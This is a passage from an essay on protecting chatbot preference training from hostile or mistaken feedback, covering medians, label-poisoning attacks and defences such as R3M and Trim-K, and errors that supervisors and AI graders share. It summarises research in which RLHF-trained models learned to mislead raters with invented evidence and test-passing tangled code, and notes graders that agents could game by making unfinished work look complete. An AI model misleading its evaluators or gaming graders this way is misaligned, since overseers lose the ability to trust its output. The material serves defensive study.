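| The model wants to count someone's votes backwards | A liar, a misread instruction or a minority view | Set the votes aside and ask the person to explain a few of them |

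The company should run these checks each time it recalculates the scores, and compare the weighted labels with a plain majority vote. Where the two differ, a person should check which accounts changed the outcome. If one or two accounts caused most of the changes on a subject, an expert should confirm those labels before anyone trains on them.

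## Combining feedback so that a minority cannot steer the model

Suppose ten supervisors score a proposed change to a chatbot's instructions from 0 to 10, and the pass mark is 5. Seven honest supervisors give 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and three hostile ones each give 10. The mean is 5.1, so the change passes, although no honest supervisor scored it above 4. The median, the midpoint of the ordered scores, is 3.5. The trimmed mean, which here averages the scores left after dropping the three highest and three lowest, is also 3.5. The change fails under either of these rules.

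A median limits how much any one supervisor can change the result in a single vote, however good their record is, so it works even if the company doesn't know who is hostile. Reliability weights, by contrast, depend on a supervisor's record, which a patient attacker can build up.

### How many bad scores a rule can take

Statisticians measure this protection by a rule's breakdown point, the smallest share of bad inputs that can move the result as far as an attacker likes. If scores have no upper limit, one bad score can break a mean, because a supervisor who could enter 1,000 would decide every vote alone. So limiting scores to a scale from 0 to 10 already gives some protection. A median breaks down when half of the scores are bad, and a trimmed mean breaks down when the bad scores outnumber those it drops from one end. The table adds hostile supervisors, who all give 10, to the same seven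 honest ones.

| Hostile supervisors | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 4 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 7 |
| 8 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 10 |

Once hostile supervisors are the majority, the median does worse than the mean, because it ignores the honest minority completely.

A minority can also win below the breakdown point if honest people disagree. Suppose the honest scores are 3, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 7, with a median of 4. Three hostile scores of 10 raise the median to 6, and the change passes. The median guarantees only that a hostile minority can't push the result outside the range of honest scores. It is also less precise than a mean when nobody is hostile, needing about 57% more people for the same precision if honest scores follow a bell curve.

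### Attacks on weighted averages

In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) attacked methods that average workers' numerical answers, giving more weight to workers who are usually close to the consensus. In one dataset, 38 workers had scored the emotion in 700 texts on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten workers per text. When attackers made up 10% of the workforce, the average error reached 93.69.

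That figure is the squared distance between the results with and without the attack, so the typical shift was about 10 points, not almost half the scale. This is still a large shift for one attacker per targeted text. To move a plain average of 11 scores by 10 points, one person would have to give a score more than 100 points away from the average of the others. The weighting probably gave the attackers more influence, since in a test with 20% attackers, they ended up with higher weights than the honest workers.

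Fang and colleagues tested two defences. The first sorts the scores for an item, splits them into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. If the ten scores in the opening example are split into five pairs and weighted equally, the averages are 2, 3, 3.5, 7 and 10, so the result is 3.5. The second defence removes the workers whose absence would change the results most.

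Removing the most influential workers and using the median of groups both reduced the damage. Removing workers did better, but that defence was given the number of attackers, which a company usually wouldn't know. The median of groups doesn't need that number, but it weakens as attackers become more common. With 30% attackers in a dataset of temperature forecasts, its squared error was still 14.57, or a shift of nearly 4 degrees. Removing the most influential workers could also remove an expert who correctly disagrees with everyone else, since that expert is influential too.

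### Correcting for a known error rate

Preference training fits a model to many labels on different pairs, so it has no single list of scores to take a median of. Researchers have instead changed the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapt DPO's loss to a known error rate. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, their corrected loss for each label is

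[(1 − ε) × loss(label as given) − ε × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

Over many labels, the errors cancel. Let L be the loss for the right label and L′ the loss for the wrong one. A share 1 − ε of the labels is right and a share ε is wrong, so the average of the top line is

(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L − εL′] + ε[(1 − ε)L′ − εL] = (1 − 2ε)L

Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves L, the loss that clean labels would have given.

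Dividing by 1 − 2ε causes problems as the noise rate ε approaches one half. At 20% noise, the loss for the given label is weighted by 1.33 and the loss for its reverse by −0.33. At 45% noise, the weights are 5.5 and −4.5, so training depends on small differences between large, noisy numbers. The proven upper bound on the error also grows with 1 / (1 − 2ε), so it is five times as high at 40% noise as with clean labels.

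The correction doesn't identify which labels are wrong. Suppose the model correctly gives one answer a three-point lead. Setting the correction for 20% noise raises the strength of a false label, which contradicts the lead, from 0.95 to 1.29, and that of a true label, which agrees with it, from 0.05 to 0.38. True labels gain proportionally more, so about three of them balance a false one instead of about twenty.

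This method works if every label is equally likely to be wrong and the company knows the rate. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose the rate by trying several values and comparing the results on held-out data. They tested the method on generating positive film reviews and on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. With added noise, it did better than plain DPO and label smoothing, an older technique that trains the model to be less certain of every label.

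Xu and colleagues estimate an error rate for each comparison instead of using a single rate for all of them. A label with an estimated 50% chance of being wrong has no effect, and training can reverse a label with a higher estimate. This method suits errors that depend on something visible, such as the length of an answer. On questions of value, the method poses the same risk to a sincere minority as GLAD does.

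### An outlier term for each label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, introduced a method called R3M that gives every label its own adjustment, δ:

P(chosen answer preferred) = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ)

A large δ explains a label that the scores r can't explain. With no restriction, the method could explain every label in this way and learn nothing, so training adds a penalty of λ × |δ| for each label. The best value of δ is then

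δ = log(1/λ − 1) − (r(chosen) − r(rejected)), or zero if this is negative

If λ is 0.5, the logarithm is zero, so a label that agrees with the model gets no adjustment. A label that contradicts a three-point lead gets a δ of 3, which reduces the strength of its push from 0.95 to 0.5. Substituting the formula for δ into the first equation shows that no label can push with a strength above λ. R3M therefore caps each label's influence but doesn't remove it, so a hundred false labels on the same subject still add up.

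Bukharin and colleagues assume that outliers are rare. They prove that the error in the learned scores shrinks as data grows, provided that the number of outliers grows more slowly than the number of labels. In a real workforce, the share of wrong labels may stay the same however many labels the company buys. The theorem also sets the penalty at a level that corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above, where every δ is zero. Its guarantee therefore applies equally to ordinary training, and any evidence that the outlier terms help has to come from the experiments.

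Those experiments included three simulated robots, and R3M did better than ordinary training in 26 of the 27 combinations of robot and noise. The hardest noise reversed the comparisons with the clearest answers. In the table, 1 means the robot did as well as one trained on the true reward, and each cell gives ordinary training first and R3M second.

| Clearest comparisons reversed | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
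|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.19 → 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.15 → 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 → 0.21 | 0.21 → 0.26 | 0.08 → 0.16 |

When a quarter of the comparisons were reversed, R3M did better than ordinary training but was still useless for controlling a robot. Wu's small language reward model mostly withstood a similar reversal, but the robot results are a reason not to rely on that elsewhere.

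For language, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on two existing datasets without adding errors. Another chatbot compared the answers to 800 prompts with those the model gave before preference training. R3M raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. It used outlier terms for 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. A simpler method trained one model, dropped the pairs where its scores were close or contradicted the label, and trained again. This method reached 62.6% on summaries but only 55.1% on dialogue, and it took twice the computation. Gaps of four points on 800 prompts are encouraging but not conclusive.

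*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of a trimmed mean more directly. If a share ε of the comparisons may be corrupt, the method looks for the scores and the subset containing a share 1 − ε of the comparisons that best fit each other. It drops the comparisons that fit worst with the rest, whereas R3M keeps them and limits their influence.

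### Newer methods on the same data

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) compared several corrections for wrong labels on one benchmark. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons, after flipping some of the labels at random. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each comparison a weight between 1 (trusted) and 0 (reversed), and lowers the weight only when the model clearly contradicts the label. PLC-DPO, by Cho and colleagues, estimates whether each label is right, reversed or should be a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses. In the table, 50% means a reward model rated the answers as good as those from ordinary DPO with clean labels.

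| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing, given the true rate | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues' correction, given the true rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The correction for a known rate of flipped labels recovered only part of the loss, even though it had the exact rate. The two newer methods lost nothing, a strong result for random errors. But both also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped, so part of their advantage doesn't come from handling wrong labels. PLC-DPO applied its corrections to flipped labels no more often than chance would, so it doesn't work here by finding the errors, and a company shouldn't use it to decide which annotators to investigate.

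RW-DPO was more selective, though still far from accurate. It flagged 30% to 31% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. It did much better in a simulation where only clear comparisons had wrong labels, flagging 95% of the wrong labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. Outlier terms that used R3M's kind of penalty flagged 99% of the wrong labels in that simulation, but also 35% of the correct ones.

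Luo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any method when each pair has one label. Suppose someone knows the true scores exactly, and half of all labels are reversed. The smallest possible chance of misjudging whether a particular label is reversed is

1 / (1 + e^lead)

where the lead is the gap between the two answers' scores. This is 27% for a one-point lead and 5% for a three-point lead. On a close question, an honest person often picks the answer that most people like less, and a single label can't show whether that happened or somebody lied.

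### A budget of hostile flips

All of these tests used errors that the researchers generated by a fixed rule, with no attacker choosing which labels would do most harm. Yang and colleagues, in October 2026, designed a defence for an attacker who can reverse up to K labels and picks them deliberately. It gives each pair an impact score:

impact = β × distance between the features of the two answers

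The features are a list of numbers describing each answer, and β is the DPO setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The score measures how much a reversed label would change the training update. An attacker who can only reverse labels can't change the score, because it depends on the two answers and not on which one the annotator chose.

The main method, Trim-K, deletes the K pairs with the highest impact before training. Soft-Trim-K keeps them with reduced weights. If a pair has rank j among those K, with 1 the highest impact, its weight is

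e^(−(K + 1 − j) / τ)

where a small τ comes close to deleting the pairs and a large one comes close to ordinary DPO. Neither method tries to work out which labels the attacker reversed.

The researchers tested this on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, with 48,000 labels reversed. They measured the distance between the resulting model and one trained on clean data, where zero means the models are identical. When the attacker reversed the pairs with the highest impact, ordinary DPO ended at 0.155, Soft-Trim-K at 0.064 and Trim-K at 0.018. This is close to a best case for Trim-K, because it deletes the highest-impact pairs. The researchers also tested an attack aimed at a particular target, giving both DPO and Trim-K a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Trim-K ended at 0.118, 9% closer to the clean model than DPO at 0.130.

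The proofs and the main experiments use a simple weighted-sum model, not a chatbot. The proofs also assume that K is at least the true number of reversed labels, so the guarantee no longer holds if the company sets K too low. Setting K too high throws away good data. In further tests with smaller attacks, the bias from the defence could outweigh the damage from the attack.

The guarantee is weak. For ordinary DPO, K reversed labels can change the average update by at most the sum of the K highest impact scores divided by the number of pairs. The simplest limit that Yang and colleagues prove for Trim-K contains that sum plus two further terms, so it is always higher. They say the result can't be used to rank methods. Trimming helps only if the model would have learned little from the deleted pairs that it doesn't learn from the remaining ones.

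### People who exaggerate

Kleine Buening and colleagues call a training method strategyproof if no supervisor can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences in their labels, whatever the other supervisors report.

Their two-person example shows how ordinary training fails this test. Suppose Ana cares only about humour and Ben only about accuracy. The chatbot can give answer A, which scores ½ for both humour and accuracy, or answer B, which scores ¾ for humour and 0 for accuracy. Training picks the answer with the highest total satisfaction.

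| What Ana reports | Reported total for A | Reported total for B | Answer chosen | Ana's real satisfaction | Ben's real satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes humour (the truth) | 1 | ¾ | A | ½ | ½ |
| Likes humour, dislikes accuracy | ½ | ¾ | B | ¾ | 0 |

Ana fakes the dislike by choosing the less accurate answer whenever two answers are equally funny. She gains ¼ and Ben loses ½. In the worst case, one person among many can reduce everyone's satisfaction to almost nothing by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about, including that person.

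Under the proposed remedy, the company uses each person's labels to estimate how much weight that person gives each quality, then takes the median weight across people for each quality. It chooses the behaviour whose worst-case result is best, allowing for uncertainty in each person's weights.

A third person, Cara, gives humour and accuracy a weight of ½ each. The three weights on accuracy are then 0, 1 and ½, so the median is ½. If Ana claims a weight of −1, the median is still ½, and answer A wins. If the company had added up the weights instead, her lie would still have worked, because B would have had a total of 1.125 against 1 for A.

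Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the possible gain from lying under this method shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), for d qualities and n comparisons per person, if those comparisons cover the possible behaviours well. Ignoring constants, with ten qualities it takes about 1,000 comparisons from each person to bring the gain down to 0.1. The limit on lost quality is more demanding:

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

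for k people, again without constants. With 100 people and ten qualities, getting the second term down to 0.1 would take ten million comparisons per person. This is an upper limit, and real losses may be far smaller, but the paper has no experiments to show how much smaller.

The proof also needs two assumptions that chatbots may not satisfy. One is that the model can raise or lower each quality without affecting the others, though a funnier answer is often less precise. The other is that the median preference approaches the average as more people join, which is true when opinions are spread evenly around the average but not when a minority cares much more than everyone else. Suppose 80 people mildly like a kind of joke, with a weight of 1, and the 20 people it targets hate it, with a weight of −10. The average is −1.2 but the median is 1, so if the company used the median to protect against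 exaggeration, it would ignore the people with the most at stake.

Without such assumptions, any strategyproof method, meaning one where nobody can gain by lying, achieves at most 1/k of the possible satisfaction in the worst case, where k is the number of people giving feedback. The proof relies on a 1970s theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that a strategyproof voting rule with three or more possible outcomes must always follow one particular voter. Suppose ten people each love a different answer but share a second choice that they like almost as much. Choosing that answer would satisfy everyone almost fully. A rule that follows one person satisfies only her, so the average satisfaction is about a tenth of what it could have been. A company will usually do better to accept that people can gain a little by exaggerating and to limit how much they can gain.

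### What goes wrong when the data comes from chatbot feedback

The median in the opening example works because ten people scored the same change. Companies can have several people score each new instruction, entry in a shared revision store or training setting, because these changes are few and affect many users. Most preference pairs have only one label, so taking the median would leave a mistaken or malicious label unchanged.

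A company could get round this by splitting its supervisors at random into nine groups, training a reward model on each group's labels and using the median of the nine scores. Four hostile people could corrupt at most four of the models, and those models' scores alone couldn't set the median. But each model would learn from only a ninth of the data, and if there were 40 hostile people, every group would probably contain at least one. The approach suits a large workforce that might contain a few attackers.

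False labels can be rare overall but still be the majority on one subject. Suppose one answer on a subject is plainly better, and the company believes that 10% of all labels are wrong. The table shows the probability that training would assign to the better answer, calculated as the point where the pushes from true and false labels balance.

| False labels on the subject | Ordinary training | Correction for a 10% error rate | R3M with λ = 0.5 |
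|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 100% | 94% |
| 40% | 60% | 62.5% | 67% |
| 80% | 20% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Both methods help if most labels are true but make matters worse otherwise. If 80% of the labels are false, R3M treats the true ones as outliers and caps their influence. The correction for random errors assumes that most labels on any subject are right, so it reinforces the majority label even when that label is false. A company that uses one of these methods to stop a targeted attack could therefore help the attacker.

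A robust method may also discard feedback from the one person who is right. Suppose eight supervisors give a proposed medical answer 8 out of 10, and a pharmacist gives it 0 because it recommends a dangerous combination of drugs. The median is 8 and the mean is 7.1, so averaging wouldn't protect patients either. With training data, the problem is harder to see, because trimming removes the pharmacist's labels and nothing in the finished model shows that she objected.

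### Limits on each person and each subject

The simplest reply to a concentrated attack is to cap how much one person can contribute. Suppose five accounts submit 100 false ratings about a drug, and 20 other users submit one honest rating each. If each account counts once per subject, the false share drops from 83% to 20%, and any of the methods above can handle the rest. The company can apply a looser cap by giving each of a person's labels a weight of

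cap / number of labels from that person on that subject

whenever the number is above the cap.

Caps depend on the company's checks on who owns each account, because an attacker with 21 accounts would outvote the 20 honest users again. They also penalise hard-working specialists. With a cap of 20, someone who has given 400 careful labels counts no more than someone who has given 20. The company should therefore set higher caps for annotators whose identity it has checked, and separately limit the total weight of public feedback.

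The count also has to be separate for each subject. A cap of 20 labels per account across the whole dataset would still let five accounts put all 100 false ratings on one drug. If fewer than about 20 independent people have rated a subject, the company shouldn't let public ratings change the model's answers on it until an expert has reviewed the ratings. This is frustrating when users report a real error on a rare subject and the model doesn't change, but an expert can correct the error directly.

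The company needs to give the pharmacist a way to object outside the vote. It can let a qualified supervisor pause a change by giving a written reason, which a second expert checks. A hostile supervisor could use this to block good changes, so each person should have a limited number of pauses. A delay usually does less damage than a harmful change, but not when the change fixes something dangerous, so in that case the second expert should decide the same day. Training software can similarly send the labels it trims to an expert, starting with those from people who know the subject.

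### Which method suits which threat

Models need less protection against errors that shrink over time. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, study supervisors who improve with practice, with errors in round t proportional in size to t^(ρ − 1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. They prove that the total loss over T rounds must grow at least as fast as the larger of √T and T^ρ, and give an algorithm that nearly achieves this. If ρ is ½ or less, the early mistakes don't make the loss grow any faster than it would without them. New annotators who are visibly improving may therefore need only some extra checks in their first weeks. The result doesn't apply to attackers, who have no reason to improve.

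| Threat | Method | What the company needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few hostile votes on one proposed change | Median | Several people scoring the same change | Half of the voters are hostile, or honest voters are split around the pass mark |
| Random slips in preference labels | RW-DPO or PLC-DPO, or the correction for a known rate if simplicity matters | For the correction, a good estimate of the error rate | False labels are the majority on a subject |
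| Rare but glaring errors | R3M | Few wrong labels overall | Wrong labels are common or coordinated |
| Many deliberate flips across the dataset | Trim-K or Soft-Trim-K | An upper limit on the number of flips | The attack is small, so deleting data costs more than the attack would |
| A flood of false ratings on one subject | A cap for each person and subject, with a minimum number of raters | Accounts that belong to different people | The attacker controls more accounts than there are honest raters |
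| Exaggerated preferences | Median of each person's fitted preferences | Hundreds or thousands of labels from each person | A minority has much stronger feelings than the majority |
| A lone expert who sees a danger | A pause with a written reason | A second expert | Hostile supervisors use up reviewers' time |

A company can use several of these together, but it should apply the caps before training. Otherwise, an attacker's extra labels help determine the estimated error rate and which labels look like outliers. The company should also train a second model without the robust method and compare the two. If their answers differ on a subject, an expert should read the labels on that subject that the method trimmed or weakened before the company chooses between the models.

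## Handling errors that all supervisors share

Medians, caps and reliability weights protect against a minority of mistaken or malicious supervisors, but they don't help when all supervisors make the same mistake. This can happen even if they are all careful and well-meaning, because a wrong answer may be hard to tell from a right one.

Suppose five annotators are each right 80% of the time overall, but 10% of items fool all of them. To average 80%, each must be right on 0.8 / 0.9 = 88.9% of the other items. The majority is right on 98.8% of those, so its accuracy over all items is

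0.9 × 0.988 = 0.89

The same five people would reach 94.2% if their errors were independent. No number of further annotators can lift the majority above 90%.

| Annotators | Majority accuracy, independent errors | Majority accuracy, 10% of items fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 90.0% |

Shared errors also make agreement misleading. If errors were independent, a unanimous answer from the five supervisors would be wrong about once in 1,000 times. Here a unanimous answer is wrong one time in six, because all five give the same wrong answer on every item that fools the panel. When the panel splits, its majority is right 97% of the time. A company that sends only disputed items to an expert would therefore have her check the more reliable answers and never see a shared mistake.

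### Why training makes shared errors worse

In ordinary crowdsourcing, the annotators' judgments don't change the items they label. If 2% of photographs fool everyone, about 2% of the labels will be wrong for that reason. But a chatbot's answers change in response to its supervisors' judgments, because developers train it on what the supervisors approve.

Suppose a chatbot starts out giving right answers 60% of the time, obviously wrong ones 38% and convincing wrong ones 2%. If supervisors like the right and the convincing wrong answers equally, training removes the obvious errors and keeps the ratio between the other two the same. Convincing errors rise only to 3% of answers, but they are now the only errors left. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly argues that the errors remaining in AI-written research after training on human feedback will resemble those that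 people don't spot.

The result is much worse if supervisors slightly prefer the convincing error. Because preference training trades high scores against drift from the starting model, the chatbot that best satisfies it has changed the odds between two answers by a factor of

e^(lead in score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty on drift. If supervisors choose the convincing error over the right answer 62% of the time, its lead is half a point. With β at 0.1, the factor is 148, and convincing errors go from 2% of answers to 83%. Real training may stop well short of this, but it pushes in the same direction.

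### Answers that are too hard to judge

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two models with about 7 billion parameters each. One model answered questions about passages several thousand words long and argued for its answers. The other wrote short programs. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to check each answer, and ten students who knew Python, who had ten minutes to check each program and could run it.

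| Task and training signal | Raters' error rate: before → after | Wrong answers that raters accepted: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model from general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model from judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, though the answers were hardly more correct. The reading model got better at inventing evidence and keeping false arguments consistent. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests raters tried.

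The reading results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training software cut off most of each passage, leaving too little information to answer the question in about 87% of cases. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward only how an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the two reading set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the study with human raters.

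*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the same critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They defend hiding the passage as realistic, because people with little time can't check long documents. That is true of some annotation work, but hiding the passage means the experiment tests supervisors who can't see the evidence. The programming result holds up better, even though the software also cut off about a third of the programming problems. The critics would be somewhat surprised if their objections explained most of that effect. The raters made real errors in every setup, but it is still uncertain how often normal training produces answers like these.

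Later studies with stronger models have measured how well people judge answers, but not whether training makes the answers harder to judge. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) compared 416 people with Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini on 3,957 items, such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan. Panels of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. Even a perfect method of choosing between the panel's answer and Sonnet's would have been wrong on that 22%. The researchers chose tasks that models find hard, so ordinary work should have fewer shared errors.

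### When everyone asks the same assistant

Supervisors who consult the same chatbot pick up the same mistakes from it. This may have happened with the OpenAI contractors who had AI do their rating. Some projects openly allow such help. The annotation rules in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) let annotators use chatbots as aids but forbid relying on them fully.

Shi and colleagues show why a ban on full reliance may not be enough. In one condition, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. Panels with this help were about as accurate overall as panels without it, at 61.7%. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With Gemini's help, which broke each task into smaller questions, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers didn't design these comparisons to prove cause and effect, but the drops are large.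 A company that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the loss of more than a third of its useful corrections.

How much an AI assistant helps people check facts seems to depend heavily on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people fact-check Gemini's answers with different kinds of AI help. On sentences where the AI checker was unsure, showing people search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker's own verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be chance. Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

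Showing people evidence without the AI's verdict is therefore the best-supported form of help, but its benefit may not last. In later experiments, after the pool of raters had gained practice, evidence made no measurable difference, and showing the AI's verdict with its reasoning and confidence made people less accurate than when they worked alone. A company should keep testing its tools and measure how often people correct the AI when it is wrong.

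Supervisors may notice an AI's error without changing their own judgment. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI grader of teaching videos and flagged 44% of the errors researchers had planted. They rarely changed their own ratings afterwards, even when they had disagreed with the AI. The company should therefore collect the expert's own judgment before showing the AI's.

### AI graders with the same blind spots

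Companies also use language models to grade answers, often several at once. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how similar two models' mistakes are with a score called CAPA:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, based on the probability each gives to every option. Chance agreement is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Two models that are always certain and are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65%, of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their score is 0.71. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement, so the score rises when models make the same mistake.

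Goel and colleagues had nine models grade answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every grader favoured models similar to itself, even after the researchers allowed for true accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike.

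*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices.

Newer models haven't escaped the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested panels of graders on 400 preference pairs. They convert the average correlation between graders' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent votes:

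n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The five annotators in the opening example have a correlation of 0.44, so they count as 1.8 independent votes.

| Panel of graders | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
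| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would, so using graders from different companies adds little independence. Adding the small models doubled the number of effective votes, but the majority vote of all eleven models was still less accurate than that of the best three. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%. Adding different graders is therefore worthwhile only if they are also reasonably accurate.

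Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the high correlation. Suppose two graders make independent errors and are each 95% accurate, but 4% of the answers in the key are wrong. Whenever both graders are right and the key is wrong, the calculation counts a shared error. Their measured accuracy would be about 91%, and the correlation between their errors would appear to be 0.40. Hossain and colleagues show that random errors in the key barely affect the result for their small models, but those models make far more real mistakes than the key falsely adds. Before concluding that its best graders tend to make the same mistakes, a company should have a person recheck the key for the items that all of them were marked wrong on.

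*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is less open to this objection because 100 people labelled each item. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and when they were unanimous, they were right on 91% of items. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Some of these sentences are ambiguous, but about half of the shared errors were of the same kind, with the models reporting a contradiction where most people didn't.

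Graders can also err mostly in one direction. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), people and an AI grader judged attempts at a task. The AI grader passed 39.9% of the attempts that people had failed, and failed only 1.8% of those that people had passed. An agent trained on that grader's scores would gain little by finishing the work if it could make unfinished work look complete.

### The one annotator who notices

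Shared errors can give more accurate supervisors lower reliability scores. Suppose one of the five annotators correctly judges the 10% of items that fool the other four, and all five are equally good at the rest. Her true accuracy is 90% and theirs is 80%. If the company scores people by how often they match the majority, she gets 80% and they get 90%.

Dawid and Skene's method usually starts from the same majority and assumes independent errors, so it is likely to reduce her influence further. Kohli tried this method and accuracy weights on the nine AI graders. Even with access to the right answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved. No weighting can correct an item that every grader gets wrong.

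Her record will probably get worse as training continues, because the model stops making the mistakes that everyone notices and a larger share of the rest are ones only she can see. A company that dismisses its lowest scorer would lose the one person who could correct those mistakes.

An inexpensive test can protect her. When she disagrees with all four colleagues in this example, she is right 62% of the time, so an expert who checked ten of those disagreements against a source would expect to side with her in about six. A careless annotator would be right far less often. The company should run this test on anyone who often dissents alone on questions of fact before lowering that person's weight.

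### Evidence from outside the panel

A later outcome, such as a program crashing on real data or a forecast turning out to be false, can expose a shared mistake because it doesn't depend on what the supervisors believed. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on whether answers were correct instead of whether raters approved of them, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. For programs, they checked correctness by running about 34 tests on each problem instead of only the two easiest.

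Checking supervisors' judgments against real outcomes is the strongest remedy for errors they all share, but many outcomes arrive late and some never arrive. A company may not learn for months whether medical advice helped, and no later result will show whether a poem is good. The company should keep a record of the answers and who approved them, so that it can correct old labels once the outcomes are known.

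When no outcome is available, an expert can audit a random sample of answers, which must include unanimous ones. In the opening example, 30 randomly chosen unanimous answers would contain about five errors, and the chance of finding none is 0.4%. If only 1% of unanimous answers were wrong, the expert would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. She also needs more time or better sources than the annotators had, or she may miss the same errors they did.

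AI graders can do only part of this auditing. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a grader no more capable than the model it grades can at best halve the number of true labels (here, expert judgments) needed. With such a grader, an audit that needed 300 expert judgments would still need at least 150.

Combining people with models is more promising than combining models with each other, since people and models make less similar errors. Shi and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.41 between people and a model, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. But it is hard to know which to believe on a given item. Across 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure, the study's methods for choosing between them did 0.3 points worse on average than always using the better source.

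Jain and colleagues had more success by sending people only the sentences on which the AI was least confident. This raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people also saw the evidence. But more than half of the AI's mistakes were on sentences where it was confident, and people never saw those. A company using this method still needs to randomly audit the confident answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that using different model families makes errors less correlated but doesn't remove the blind spot.

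### What users notice and AI evaluators miss

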